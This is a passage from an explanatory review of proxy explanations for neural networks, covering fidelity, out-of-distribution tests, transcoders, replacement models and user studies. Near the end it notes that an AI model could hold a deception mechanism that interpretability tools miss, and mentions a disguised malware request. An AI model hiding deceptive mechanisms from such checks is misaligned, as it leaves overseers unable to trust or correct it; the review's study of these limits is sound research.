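The projected proxy would lead a tester to underestimate how well the network handles new structures, but one-hot attention would lead them to overestimate how well it handles deep nesting. On deeply nested strings, the network sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but still gave too much to others, and made a wrong prediction. One-hot attention corrected some of these mistakes by moving all the weight to the position that already had the most.

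These proxies keep most of the original network, so there is little reason to expect a decision tree built from scratch to do better on unfamiliar inputs. But the networks were tiny and the task was artificial.

### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues therefore repeated the test on larger transformers with four layers of four attention heads, each head having its own keys and queries. They trained these transformers on about 200,000 Java functions to predict the next character. They then projected the keys and queries of one head at a time and checked how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only cases that the original network got right.

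The proxies matched the network better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the network had not seen in training. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. For repeated words, simplifying one head cut the match to 75 per cent on Java and to as low as 61 per cent on an unseen language. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current characters and copy what followed.

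But the match did not always get worse on new inputs. The proxies matched about as well on Java functions with deeper nesting as on ordinary ones, possibly because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. For transformers that translated commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions, the match was not noticeably worse when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and it was only slightly worse on longer sequences. New inputs therefore matter most when the network starts to depend on something that the proxy leaves out.

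### Eshbaugh's linearity score

Eshbaugh's linearity score is the R² between a network's outputs and those of its best linear proxy. The insurance network scored 0.92, but its proxy still predicted the true costs less accurately than ordinary linear regression did. The score measures how close the network's function is to linear, not how linear the data are. On invented data that followed the wavy curve *x* sin *x*, a network's predictions had an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was about zero.

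Eshbaugh also tested inputs outside the training range, using data on house prices in California. The training data covered only the middle 80 per cent of incomes, while the tests also included the lowest and highest 10 per cent. The errors below are root mean squared errors against the true prices.

| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Linear proxy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
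| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity, measured by R², fell sharply for the lowest incomes. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's function is highly nonlinear there. R² may also have fallen because the network's prices vary less among poorer areas, even if the proxy's errors were no larger. R² compares those errors with the variance of the network's outputs. If the average squared difference between the two models is 0.1, R² is 0.9 when the outputs have a variance of 1, but 0.5 when they have a variance of 0.2.

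Fidelity was about the same for the highest incomes as for middle incomes, but the proxy went from being much less accurate than the network to being more accurate. The network's own error rose by nearly 80 per cent. Checking only fidelity would not have revealed this.

### Fidelity was never meant to measure accuracy

One reply to Eshbaugh is that a proxy is supposed to copy the network, mistakes included. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, separates two aims that researchers often confuse. Some extract rules *using* a network to get a readable model that predicts well, and Zhou argues that they should judge the rules by accuracy alone. Others extract rules *for* a network to understand how it works, so they should consider only fidelity.

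Where the network is wrong, no set of rules can both match it and be accurate. Zhou adds that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable when the aim is to understand it, since they don't show how it works. By this standard, it is a fault that one-hot attention performs better on deeply nested brackets.

A small language model can also match a larger one without being accurate itself. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares small and large models on several tests. On two of them, HellaSwag and COPA, the small models did no better than random guessing, but their results still correlated strongly with those of the large models, which did much better than chance.

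This reply resolves the problem with the insurance result for an auditor who only wants to know what the network does, but not for a scientist who wants to learn about medical costs. It also doesn't apply to the results for low-income areas or new bracket structures, where the proxies failed to match the network itself.

### Fitting a proxy to the changes that matter

Another reply is that researchers can fit and test proxies on more than one kind of input. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations), which looks for the proxy *g* that does best under the worst of a set of changes:

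$$\min_g\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell\left(g(x+\delta),f(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

Here *f* is the network, *δ* is a change to the inputs, Δ is the set of allowed changes, and *ℓ* measures how far apart the two outputs are. Each allowed change is small and affects a few features. To make the calculation manageable, ROPE approximates the worst change for each input separately, which is stricter than using one worst change for all inputs.

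This condition rules out proxies that rely on the wrong one of two linked features. Suppose the average difference between the proxy and the network stays below *ε* even under the worst allowed change. If someone changes one feature by an allowed amount, the proxy is off by at most *ε* on average both before and after the change, so its prediction of how much the output will move is off by at most 2*ε* on average. A proxy that ignores *x*<sub>2</sub> when the network depends on it cannot meet this condition for a small *ε*, as long as the allowed changes are large enough to affect the network's answers.

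Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on a five-layer network, using bail, school and hospital records. They fitted proxies to data from one state, school district or county, then measured the proxies' fidelity on data from another. For LIME and SHAP, they fitted several local models and applied the nearest one to each case. The MUSE proxy was a set of rules. Each cell gives fidelity in the original place, then in the new one.

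| Method | Bail | School | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

ROPE's rule sets had the highest fidelity in both places for all three kinds of record, although ROPE used no data from the new place. A small drop in fidelity is not enough to recommend a proxy. ROPE's single logistic regression lost very little fidelity in the new place, but it started so low that it did not beat LIME in either place.

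The method protects only against changes that the researcher allows for. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't know in advance which changes will matter, and a switch from Java to PHP goes beyond small changes to a few features. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting their proxies to unfamiliar inputs might close some of the gaps. But a projection keeps the directions that vary most, so it could still drop a feature that varies little but matters a lot.

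Fidelity is at least easy to check on new inputs, because it only requires comparing the proxy's outputs with the network's. A bank could recompute it every month without waiting to see who repays.

A proxy can also explain a change after it has happened. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree to explain why a network's average prediction differs between two groups of inputs. Suppose a tree sorts loan applicants into two groups, and the network gives them average scores of 0.2 and 0.8. If the second group grows from 30 to 50 per cent of applicants, the overall average rises from 0.38 to 0.50, and the tree explains the whole rise. If the network's average score for the second group also rises to 0.9, the overall average reaches 0.55. The tree can't explain that part of the rise, because it treats everyone in the group alike. ShapShift assigns 0.04 of the total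 rise of 0.17, or about 24 per cent, to this unexplained part.

Bewley and colleagues grow the tree so that the network's average score within each group changes as little as possible when the data change. They compared this with an ordinary proxy tree on a network that predicts diabetes. With ten groups, the ordinary tree left unexplained 73 per cent of the difference in average score between people with low and high risk from family history, and theirs left 8.1 per cent. Across 250 changes of state or year in US census data, trees with eight groups left less than 6 per cent unexplained on average. This is a good result for such small trees, but the method needs data from after the change and explains only averages, not individual decisions.

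### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

*Position* (2026) argues that explanations tested only on the data that produced them can give an illusion of understanding. It recommends testing them on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break any shortcuts that would give the same answers. For the two linked features, this means finding inputs on which *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> differ.

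Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, used proxies to predict failures on deliberately altered data. The models they studied read a table of labelled examples and predict labels for new rows without further training. One model, TabPFNv2, behaves as if it takes a weighted vote among the labelled rows, with more weight for rows that get more attention. Another, TabICLv2, behaves as if it averages the examples in each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row. Used as proxies, the voting and averaging rules met strict standards for matching their models on 40 and 43 of 49 datasets, respectively.

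The voting rule implies that TabPFNv2 should fail if someone flips the labels of the rows that get the most attention. The averaging rule implies that TabICLv2 should fail if someone distorts the distances between rows. Biloš and colleagues made these changes, and the models failed as predicted. But both rules use numbers that the model computes afresh for each table, such as its attention weights, so they leave much of the computation to the model. The researchers also looked for failures that the rules predicted, and could easily have missed others.

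Results for text classifiers were less encouraging. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) extracts logic circuits from two language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT. On 2,000 tweets from tasks not used to build the circuits, the best circuits matched the models' answers 62 and 59 per cent of the time, compared with 43 and 46 per cent for simpler proxies that used only which words appeared.

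Li and colleagues tried to predict behaviour on new inputs by looking inside the networks instead of fitting a proxy. In some of their bracket networks, attention on familiar strings separated the positions where the nesting was broken from those where it wasn't. These networks usually checked the nesting of new strings. But when Li and colleagues made the attention uniform, some of the networks checked the nesting better. A pattern inside a network can therefore help predict its behaviour without causing it.

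Fidelity also varies between datasets when one language model stands in for another. Chlenski and colleagues found that, for the same eleven models, the median squared correlation between answers was 0.72 on questions about short passages but only 0.22 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Liu and colleagues found much less variation. Two of the small models they used to explain GPT-4o met the 90 per cent threshold on all six tasks.

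There were large differences within a dataset too. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single part of the prompt most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for choosing by word overlap with the question. In the other cases, Qwen was right only 47 per cent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help to separate the good cases from the bad ones.

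## Can a proxy copy the network's internal steps as well as its outputs?

A proxy that matches a network's outputs perfectly may still reach them by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one a program used.

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To find out, a researcher can look for the part of the model that seems to represent Texas and change it to represent California. The answer should then change to "Sacramento" if the model uses two steps, and stay the same if it uses the direct link. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify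 Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts that researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried this on their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Researchers call this kind of change an intervention. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy as mechanistically faithful to the extent that the same internal intervention has matching effects in the proxy and the network.

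This test works only if parts of the proxy correspond to parts of the network. Decompositional rule extraction meets this condition because its intermediate rules describe individual units. TREPAN grows a tree by querying the network, and the parts of that tree do not correspond to parts of the network, so a change inside the network has no equivalent in the tree.

Two models could fail the test even if they gave the same output for every possible input. Their internal differences would then matter only to someone who wanted to understand or alter the internal steps. But if researchers have compared the models only on familiar inputs, a different mechanism may also produce different outputs on new inputs, as it did in the bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained.

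### Causal proxy models

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained proxies to match both a network's outputs and how those outputs change when a concept in the input changes. Their networks predicted ratings of one to five stars from restaurant reviews in a dataset called CEBaB. The dataset starts with 2,299 real reviews. People rewrote these to change the verdict on the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else as similar as they could, which brought the total to 15,089 texts.

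For example, the review "great food, but the music was too loud" might be rewritten so that the music is pleasantly quiet. The proxy has to match the network's output on the original review. It also has to predict the network's output on the rewritten version, using only the original review and a signal that the verdict on noise is now positive.

In one kind of proxy, the signal is a special marker added to the review. The other kind uses an interchange intervention. Wu and colleagues reserve a slice of the proxy's internal numbers for each concept. They run the proxy on some other review that praises the quiet, copy the noise slice from that run, and paste it into the run on the original review. The main terms of the training loss are

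$$\alpha\,D\left(f(x),\,g(x)\right)+\beta\,D\left(f(\tilde x),\,g_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(x)\right)$$

where *f* is the network, *g* is the proxy, *x* is the original review, *x̃* is the rewritten one, and *D* measures how far apart two outputs are. *H* is the slice, *H*(*s*) is its value for the other review *s*, and *α* and *β* set the balance between the two goals. The pasted slice is the proxy's only clue that the noise has changed, so training pushes the proxy to store what it needs to know about noise there.

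Wu and colleagues measured each proxy's error as the distance between the change it predicted in the network's five outputs and the actual change. Suppose a rewrite lowers the output for four stars by 0.5 and raises the output for two stars by 0.5. A proxy that predicts no change has an error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. For a network based on the language model BERT, both kinds of proxy had an average error of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Human rewrites are expensive, so the researchers also tried pairing existing reviews that differed in only one concept. With this method, the error of the proxy with markers rose to 0.63, which was still lower than the error of earlier methods.

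The proxies also predicted ratings about as well as the networks did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four networks scored 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and their slice-based proxies scored 0.69, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.59.

These results show that the proxies can predict how the networks' outputs respond to a changed concept, but they are weaker evidence that the proxies copy the networks' internal steps. Wu and colleagues also used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite each review and then ran the original network on the result. This method's error was close to the proxies', and for one of the four networks it was lower than the slice-based proxy's (0.49 versus 0.54). A method can therefore do well on this test without modelling anything inside the network.

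The interventions also took place only inside the proxy. Each proxy began as an exact copy of its network, and training then moved the information about each concept into that concept's slice. In one example, the proxy's noise slice responded mostly to the word "loud" and its service slice to words such as "friendly" and "waiter". The same slices in the original network showed no such contrast. In this respect, training made the proxy easier to explain by making it less like the network. Wu and colleagues also suggest replacing the network with the proxy, in which case this difference is not a drawback.

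### Replacement models

The method of Ameisen and colleagues keeps much more of the original network. They study transformers, whose layers each have two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary neural network, then processes the information at each position. Both parts add their results to a running list of numbers that later layers take as input. MLPs are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

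A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It takes the same input and learns to predict the same output, but it uses a much larger set of units, called features, and only a few of them are active at once. Many features turn out to correspond to something people recognise, such as Texas. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the running list at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

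$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here *x<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the running list at layer *ℓ*, *a<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the list of feature activations, and *ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the predicted MLP output. The *W*s are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small.

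The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token (a word or part of a word), and its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each token, and its error was about 21.7 per cent.

Researchers can then draw a graph of how the features affect one another on a particular prompt. In one example, a model completed the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each strengthened features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these letter features strengthened features for writing "DAG".

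### Matching half the time, and matching exactly

The two replacement models match the original to very different degrees. The full replacement model swaps every MLP for the transcoder and leaves the attention layers unchanged. With the largest transcoder, its most likely next token was the same as the 18-layer model's in 50 per cent of cases. This figure doesn't apply to Claude. The match on ordinary text would probably be higher, because the test left out easy cases by including only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

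Errors build up in the full replacement model much as they do in a copied policy. The transcoder was trained on the original model's internal states, but from the second layer on, its own errors have already altered the states it receives.

The local replacement model avoids this by covering only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record its attention pattern. They hold this pattern fixed, along with the numbers the model divides by to keep its running list in scale. They then add an error term at every layer and position to correct the transcoder's mistakes. If the MLP's output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.6, the error term is 0.4.

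The local model therefore gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is. A transcoder that always predicted 0 would need an error term of 5. A more useful measure is how much of the answer depends on error terms. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the answer is "telephone", about 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt through the graph. The rest came from error terms, which have no explanation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the traceable share was 37 per cent.

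Holding attention fixed makes it easy to calculate each feature's direct effect on the next, but it leaves part of the computation unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why attention went to that word. It probably went there because the word followed "Aunt".

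### Match rates in 2026

Some later match rates are much higher. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen-3 language models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. The replacement models' top token matched that of the originals in 97.3 to 98.7 per cent of cases.

The results don't show that Mao and colleagues' transcoders were nearly twice as good as Anthropic's, because the tests differed. Every prompt in their test ended with a fixed piece of code that set up the answer, and they compared only the next token. In one of the three tasks, the model had to choose between "add", "update", "delete" and "none". Matching that choice is likely to be much easier than matching uncertain predictions in varied text. With only 150 prompts for each model, the best and worst results differ by two matches (148 and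 146).

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measure the loss in prediction quality instead of counting matching tokens. They use a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that reconstructs an internal state instead of predicting the result of a computation. They replace the state at a single layer with its reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and prove that

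$$R(f)\le R(g)+\epsilon+\Delta\eta$$

*R* is the expected prediction loss, *f* is the original model, and *g* is the model with the reconstruction, limited to a fixed set of features. *ε* is the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, *η* is the probability that an input needs a feature outside the set, and *Δ* is the largest possible difference in loss. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the upper limit on the loss was lower than the loss from treating every token as equally likely, which is a low standard for a language model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their guarantee covers predictions and not the causal role of individual features.

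A sparse autoencoder can score well without having meaningful features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. They grade claims about features by strength, and for the strongest claims they require researchers to change a feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

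### What the interventions found

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on 20 prompts by switching off features one at a time in the original model and measuring the effects on other features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which features influenced which others.

They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The similarity fell over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

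Larger transcoders matched the original network's outputs more often, but in this test they were no more faithful to its internal steps and, if anything, slightly less so.

Some of the successful interventions are weaker evidence than they appear. With attention held fixed, changing a feature is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next feature, because that effect follows from fixed weights. The later effects provide the real test. To change an answer, the researchers often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value instead of just switching it off. They also typically tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

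The Dallas experiment has a related weakness. Šekrst and Geld accept that it is a real check on the explanation, because Claude itself, not the replacement model, answered "Sacramento". But the Texas feature that the researchers changed belongs to the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld conclude that measuring the effect in the original model reduces the dependence on the proxy but does not remove it.

Interventions have also supported transcoder graphs for image models. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how the image model CLIP connects an icon to an abstract word, such as a burning face to "angry". The graphs led from simple features such as colours, through objects such as fire, to the word. When the researchers added strong random noise to features that carried half of the influence in a graph, the probability of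 the correct word fell about sevenfold. Adding the same noise to randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The researchers note that paths missing from the graphs may also contribute to the answer.

### A transcoder that memorises what the network does not

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large language model, so researchers also test transcoders on tiny networks whose mechanism they do know. Olah used a network that computes the absolute value of each input number. For each number it needs two ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero:

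$$|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random data with many zeros, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data identical copies of one input, *p*, with 1s in the first three places and 0s everywhere else. The transcoder then learned an extra feature that detected *p* and produced the whole output for it in one step. The network has no such feature and processes *p* like any other input.

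This happens because of the penalty on active features. The network's own method needs three active features for *p*, one for each nonzero number, but the memorised feature produces the same output alone. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the frequency of the repeated input multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

The memorised feature gives the right answer for *p* but responds wrongly to small changes in the input. Suppose its activation is ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − 2), it adds this amount to each of the first three outputs, and no other feature is active near *p*. For (1, 1, 1), the network and the transcoder both give (1, 1, 1). If the first number rises to 1.1, the network gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Someone who studied the transcoder would conclude that each number affects all three outputs, when the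 network handles the numbers separately.

Language models memorise some texts, so a faithful transcoder should have features for them. But a memorised feature in the transcoder looks the same whether or not the model has one too.

### A transcoder that skips a step

A second tiny network reveals a different fault. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a network with four inputs, each either 1 or −1. It has to determine whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer compares the pairs, and the second combines the results:

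$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both pairs differ, two of the four middle values are 1 and *i* is 1. Otherwise, *i* is 0.

When training penalised active features strongly enough, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It replaced the network's two-step calculation with a one-step lookup table, in which four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes and contributed directly to the final output.

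Comparing outputs can't detect this, but an intervention can. Setting *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* to zero before the second layer makes the network always answer no. In the transcoder's version, the same change has no effect because the answer doesn't depend on the middle values.

The training penalty favours this shortcut. In Anthropic's design, the penalty for a feature depends on the length of a single vector that contains its output weights for all layers. A feature that writes to four layers with a strength of 1 in each has a vector of length √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer with the same strength have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature writes to many layers than when later layers have their own features. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, which rules out this shortcut, these transcoders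 recovered both steps.

A table of answers is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impractical for most of what a language model does. Still, there are signs of the same tendency in real models. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. For example, the language model Gemma-2-2B can complete a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". With separate transcoders, much of this prediction seemed to come from general features for lists of verbs, and some from memorisation. With the cross-layer transcoder, it seemed to come purely from memorisation. Changing the verb features altered the form of the predicted word, both in this licence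 and in an invented one. This supports the first explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the model's true mechanism is unknown.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar difference when a model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, which the shorter graph omitted. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

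### Proposed remedies

Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value network, raising the first number near *p* changes only the first output, while the memorised feature changes three. A penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians would discourage that feature:

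$$\left\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\right\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two tables. Calculating it in full would take too much computation for a large model, but comparing the responses to changes in random directions gives the same result on average with much less. In the toy network, the penalty removed the memorised feature and left the others slightly distorted.

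The remedy may not work as well in real models. A transcoder could adjust its Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active, and so contribute little to its explanation. An exact match may not be desirable either, because superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that are unrelated to the concepts the model is using. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

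Matching the Jacobian of one layer also doesn't directly address a transcoder that skips layers. The researchers behind the Boolean network propose penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that skipping layers would no longer lower the total penalty. They also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within that range. They had tested neither idea when they first described them.

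*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends interchange interventions, the technique behind the slice-based proxies for restaurant reviews. Researchers could use them to check whether a replacement model's features play the same causal role as the corresponding parts of the original, and to train the replacement so that they do. The survey also calls for a mathematical limit on how far two models' internal steps can differ when their outputs match to a given degree. The toy networks show that such a limit would have to depend on more than the outputs.

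### When a mechanism is missing from the proxy

Suppose a safety team searches a replacement model for features involved in deception and finds none. Barez and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that the original model lacks a mechanism for deception, because the two models may compute the same output in different ways. The team can say only that it found no such features in the replacement model.

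The mechanism could also be in the parts the proxy leaves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software, disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. In the graph, almost everything at the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. A safety team might need to understand how a model handles unusual prompts like this one.

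A mechanism can depend on inactive features too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. An ordinary graph shows only active features, so it would leave out the suppressed ones. The researchers found the suppression by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

Mao and colleagues' study illustrates how hard it is to interpret a missing mechanism. They looked at how language models write facts to a memory, manage the stored facts, and read them to answer questions. In the smallest model, switching off the ten most important features for managing facts clearly changed its output. Doing the same for writing or reading had no detectable effect, although the model still answered 34 per cent of questions correctly.

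Mao and colleagues argue that a poor proxy can't explain this result, because the replacement model matched the original in 98.7 per cent of cases. But a close match on outputs doesn't show that the proxy has captured how the model writes and reads facts. These processes could depend on attention, which they held fixed, or on more than ten features. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the measured effect for writing rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when they switched off 100 features instead of ten. They limit their claim to the MLP pathway they traced, so their result leaves open whether the smallest model writes and reads facts in some other way.

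## Do proxy explanations help people, and should high-stakes decisions rest on them?

Fidelity measures how closely a proxy matches the original model, but not whether the explanation helps people. Researchers test that with simulation tasks, in which participants predict what a model will do. In forward simulation, they predict its output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. If participants predict better with explanations than without, they have learned something about how the model behaves.

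Tests of whether an explanation helps people predict a network's output are easy to design badly. A LIME explanation includes the linear proxy's estimate of that output, so participants who see the explanation for the same input they are asked about can copy the estimate. Participants who know nothing about the network can also do well by giving the correct answer for the input, because an accurate network usually gives it too.

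Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids both problems. They used one network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The networks were right in 81 and 83 per cent of cases, so someone who always gave the correct answer would normally predict their outputs that often. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the networks were right on only half of them, which reduced that score to 50 per cent.

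In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses across the forward and counterfactual tests.

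The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to participants' accuracy, with both tests combined. Before seeing any explanations, participants were correct about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly fixes the output) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Similar stored examples | +3.7 | +1.7 |
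| Small edits that change the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, and the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. Even if no explanation helped, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result in ten independent comparisons, so this finding needed repeating. The other gains may be real but too small for the study to detect.

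A local proxy can fail to show readers which words matter to a network. For example, one network classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The classification changed when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human". LIME had given the replaced words weights below 0.04, next to a constant of 0.91, so its explanation gave no sign that they mattered. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct, even with explanations of various kinds.

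Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed why the network had made its decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. These ratings may therefore be a poor way to find out whether an explanation helps.

### Experiments from 2026

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested global proxies on 340 people. The networks classified mushrooms and wines by six features. Some participants saw a decision tree two or three levels deep, others the weights of a linear model, and a third group a mixture. The proxy was visible in some trials and hidden in others, and participants learned the network's answer after each prediction. The researchers chose the test cases so that every proxy matched its network on 90 per cent of them.

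Seeing the tree helped participants predict the network's answers. For mushrooms, they predicted correctly 78.7 per cent of the time with the tree on screen and 63.9 per cent with it hidden. For wines, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. Showing the linear weights made no significant difference. But when the proxy was hidden, people who had learned from weights did better on wines (72.3 per cent) than people who had learned from trees. Bin Rawshan and colleagues infer that weights are easier to remember. No group went without a proxy, so it is also possible that people who could rely on a tree learned less from the feedback.

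Anyone who followed the tree exactly would have scored 90 per cent, so participants must have departed from it in at least 11 per cent of the mushroom trials. They found it even harder to change one feature of a wine so that the network would change its answer, succeeding 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with trees. All of them had passed a comprehension check on the instructions, which excluded another 300 people.

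As in Hase and Bansal's results, the benefit depended on the explanation and the data. This study didn't confirm that linear explanations help with tabular data, although its proxies were global and LIME's are local.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how accurate an explanation must be to help. They showed 200 people wavy lines classified by a simulated AI. Each line's class depended on whether one stretch of it contained an added peak or an added valley, and a heat map highlighted part of the line. The highlighted part matched that stretch exactly for some participants and overlapped with it by 85, 70 or 55 per cent for others.

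Participants predicted the class correctly 69.0, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent of the time, in that order, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The difference between full and 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive, but at 70 per cent overlap most of the benefit was gone. Even with perfect heat maps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80 per cent right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used.

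People's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy did. With perfect heat maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent still agreed, although their group's predictions were barely better than chance. Overlap is a different measure from fidelity, and the study used no real network and had no group without explanations, so developers can't use it to decide what fidelity to aim for.

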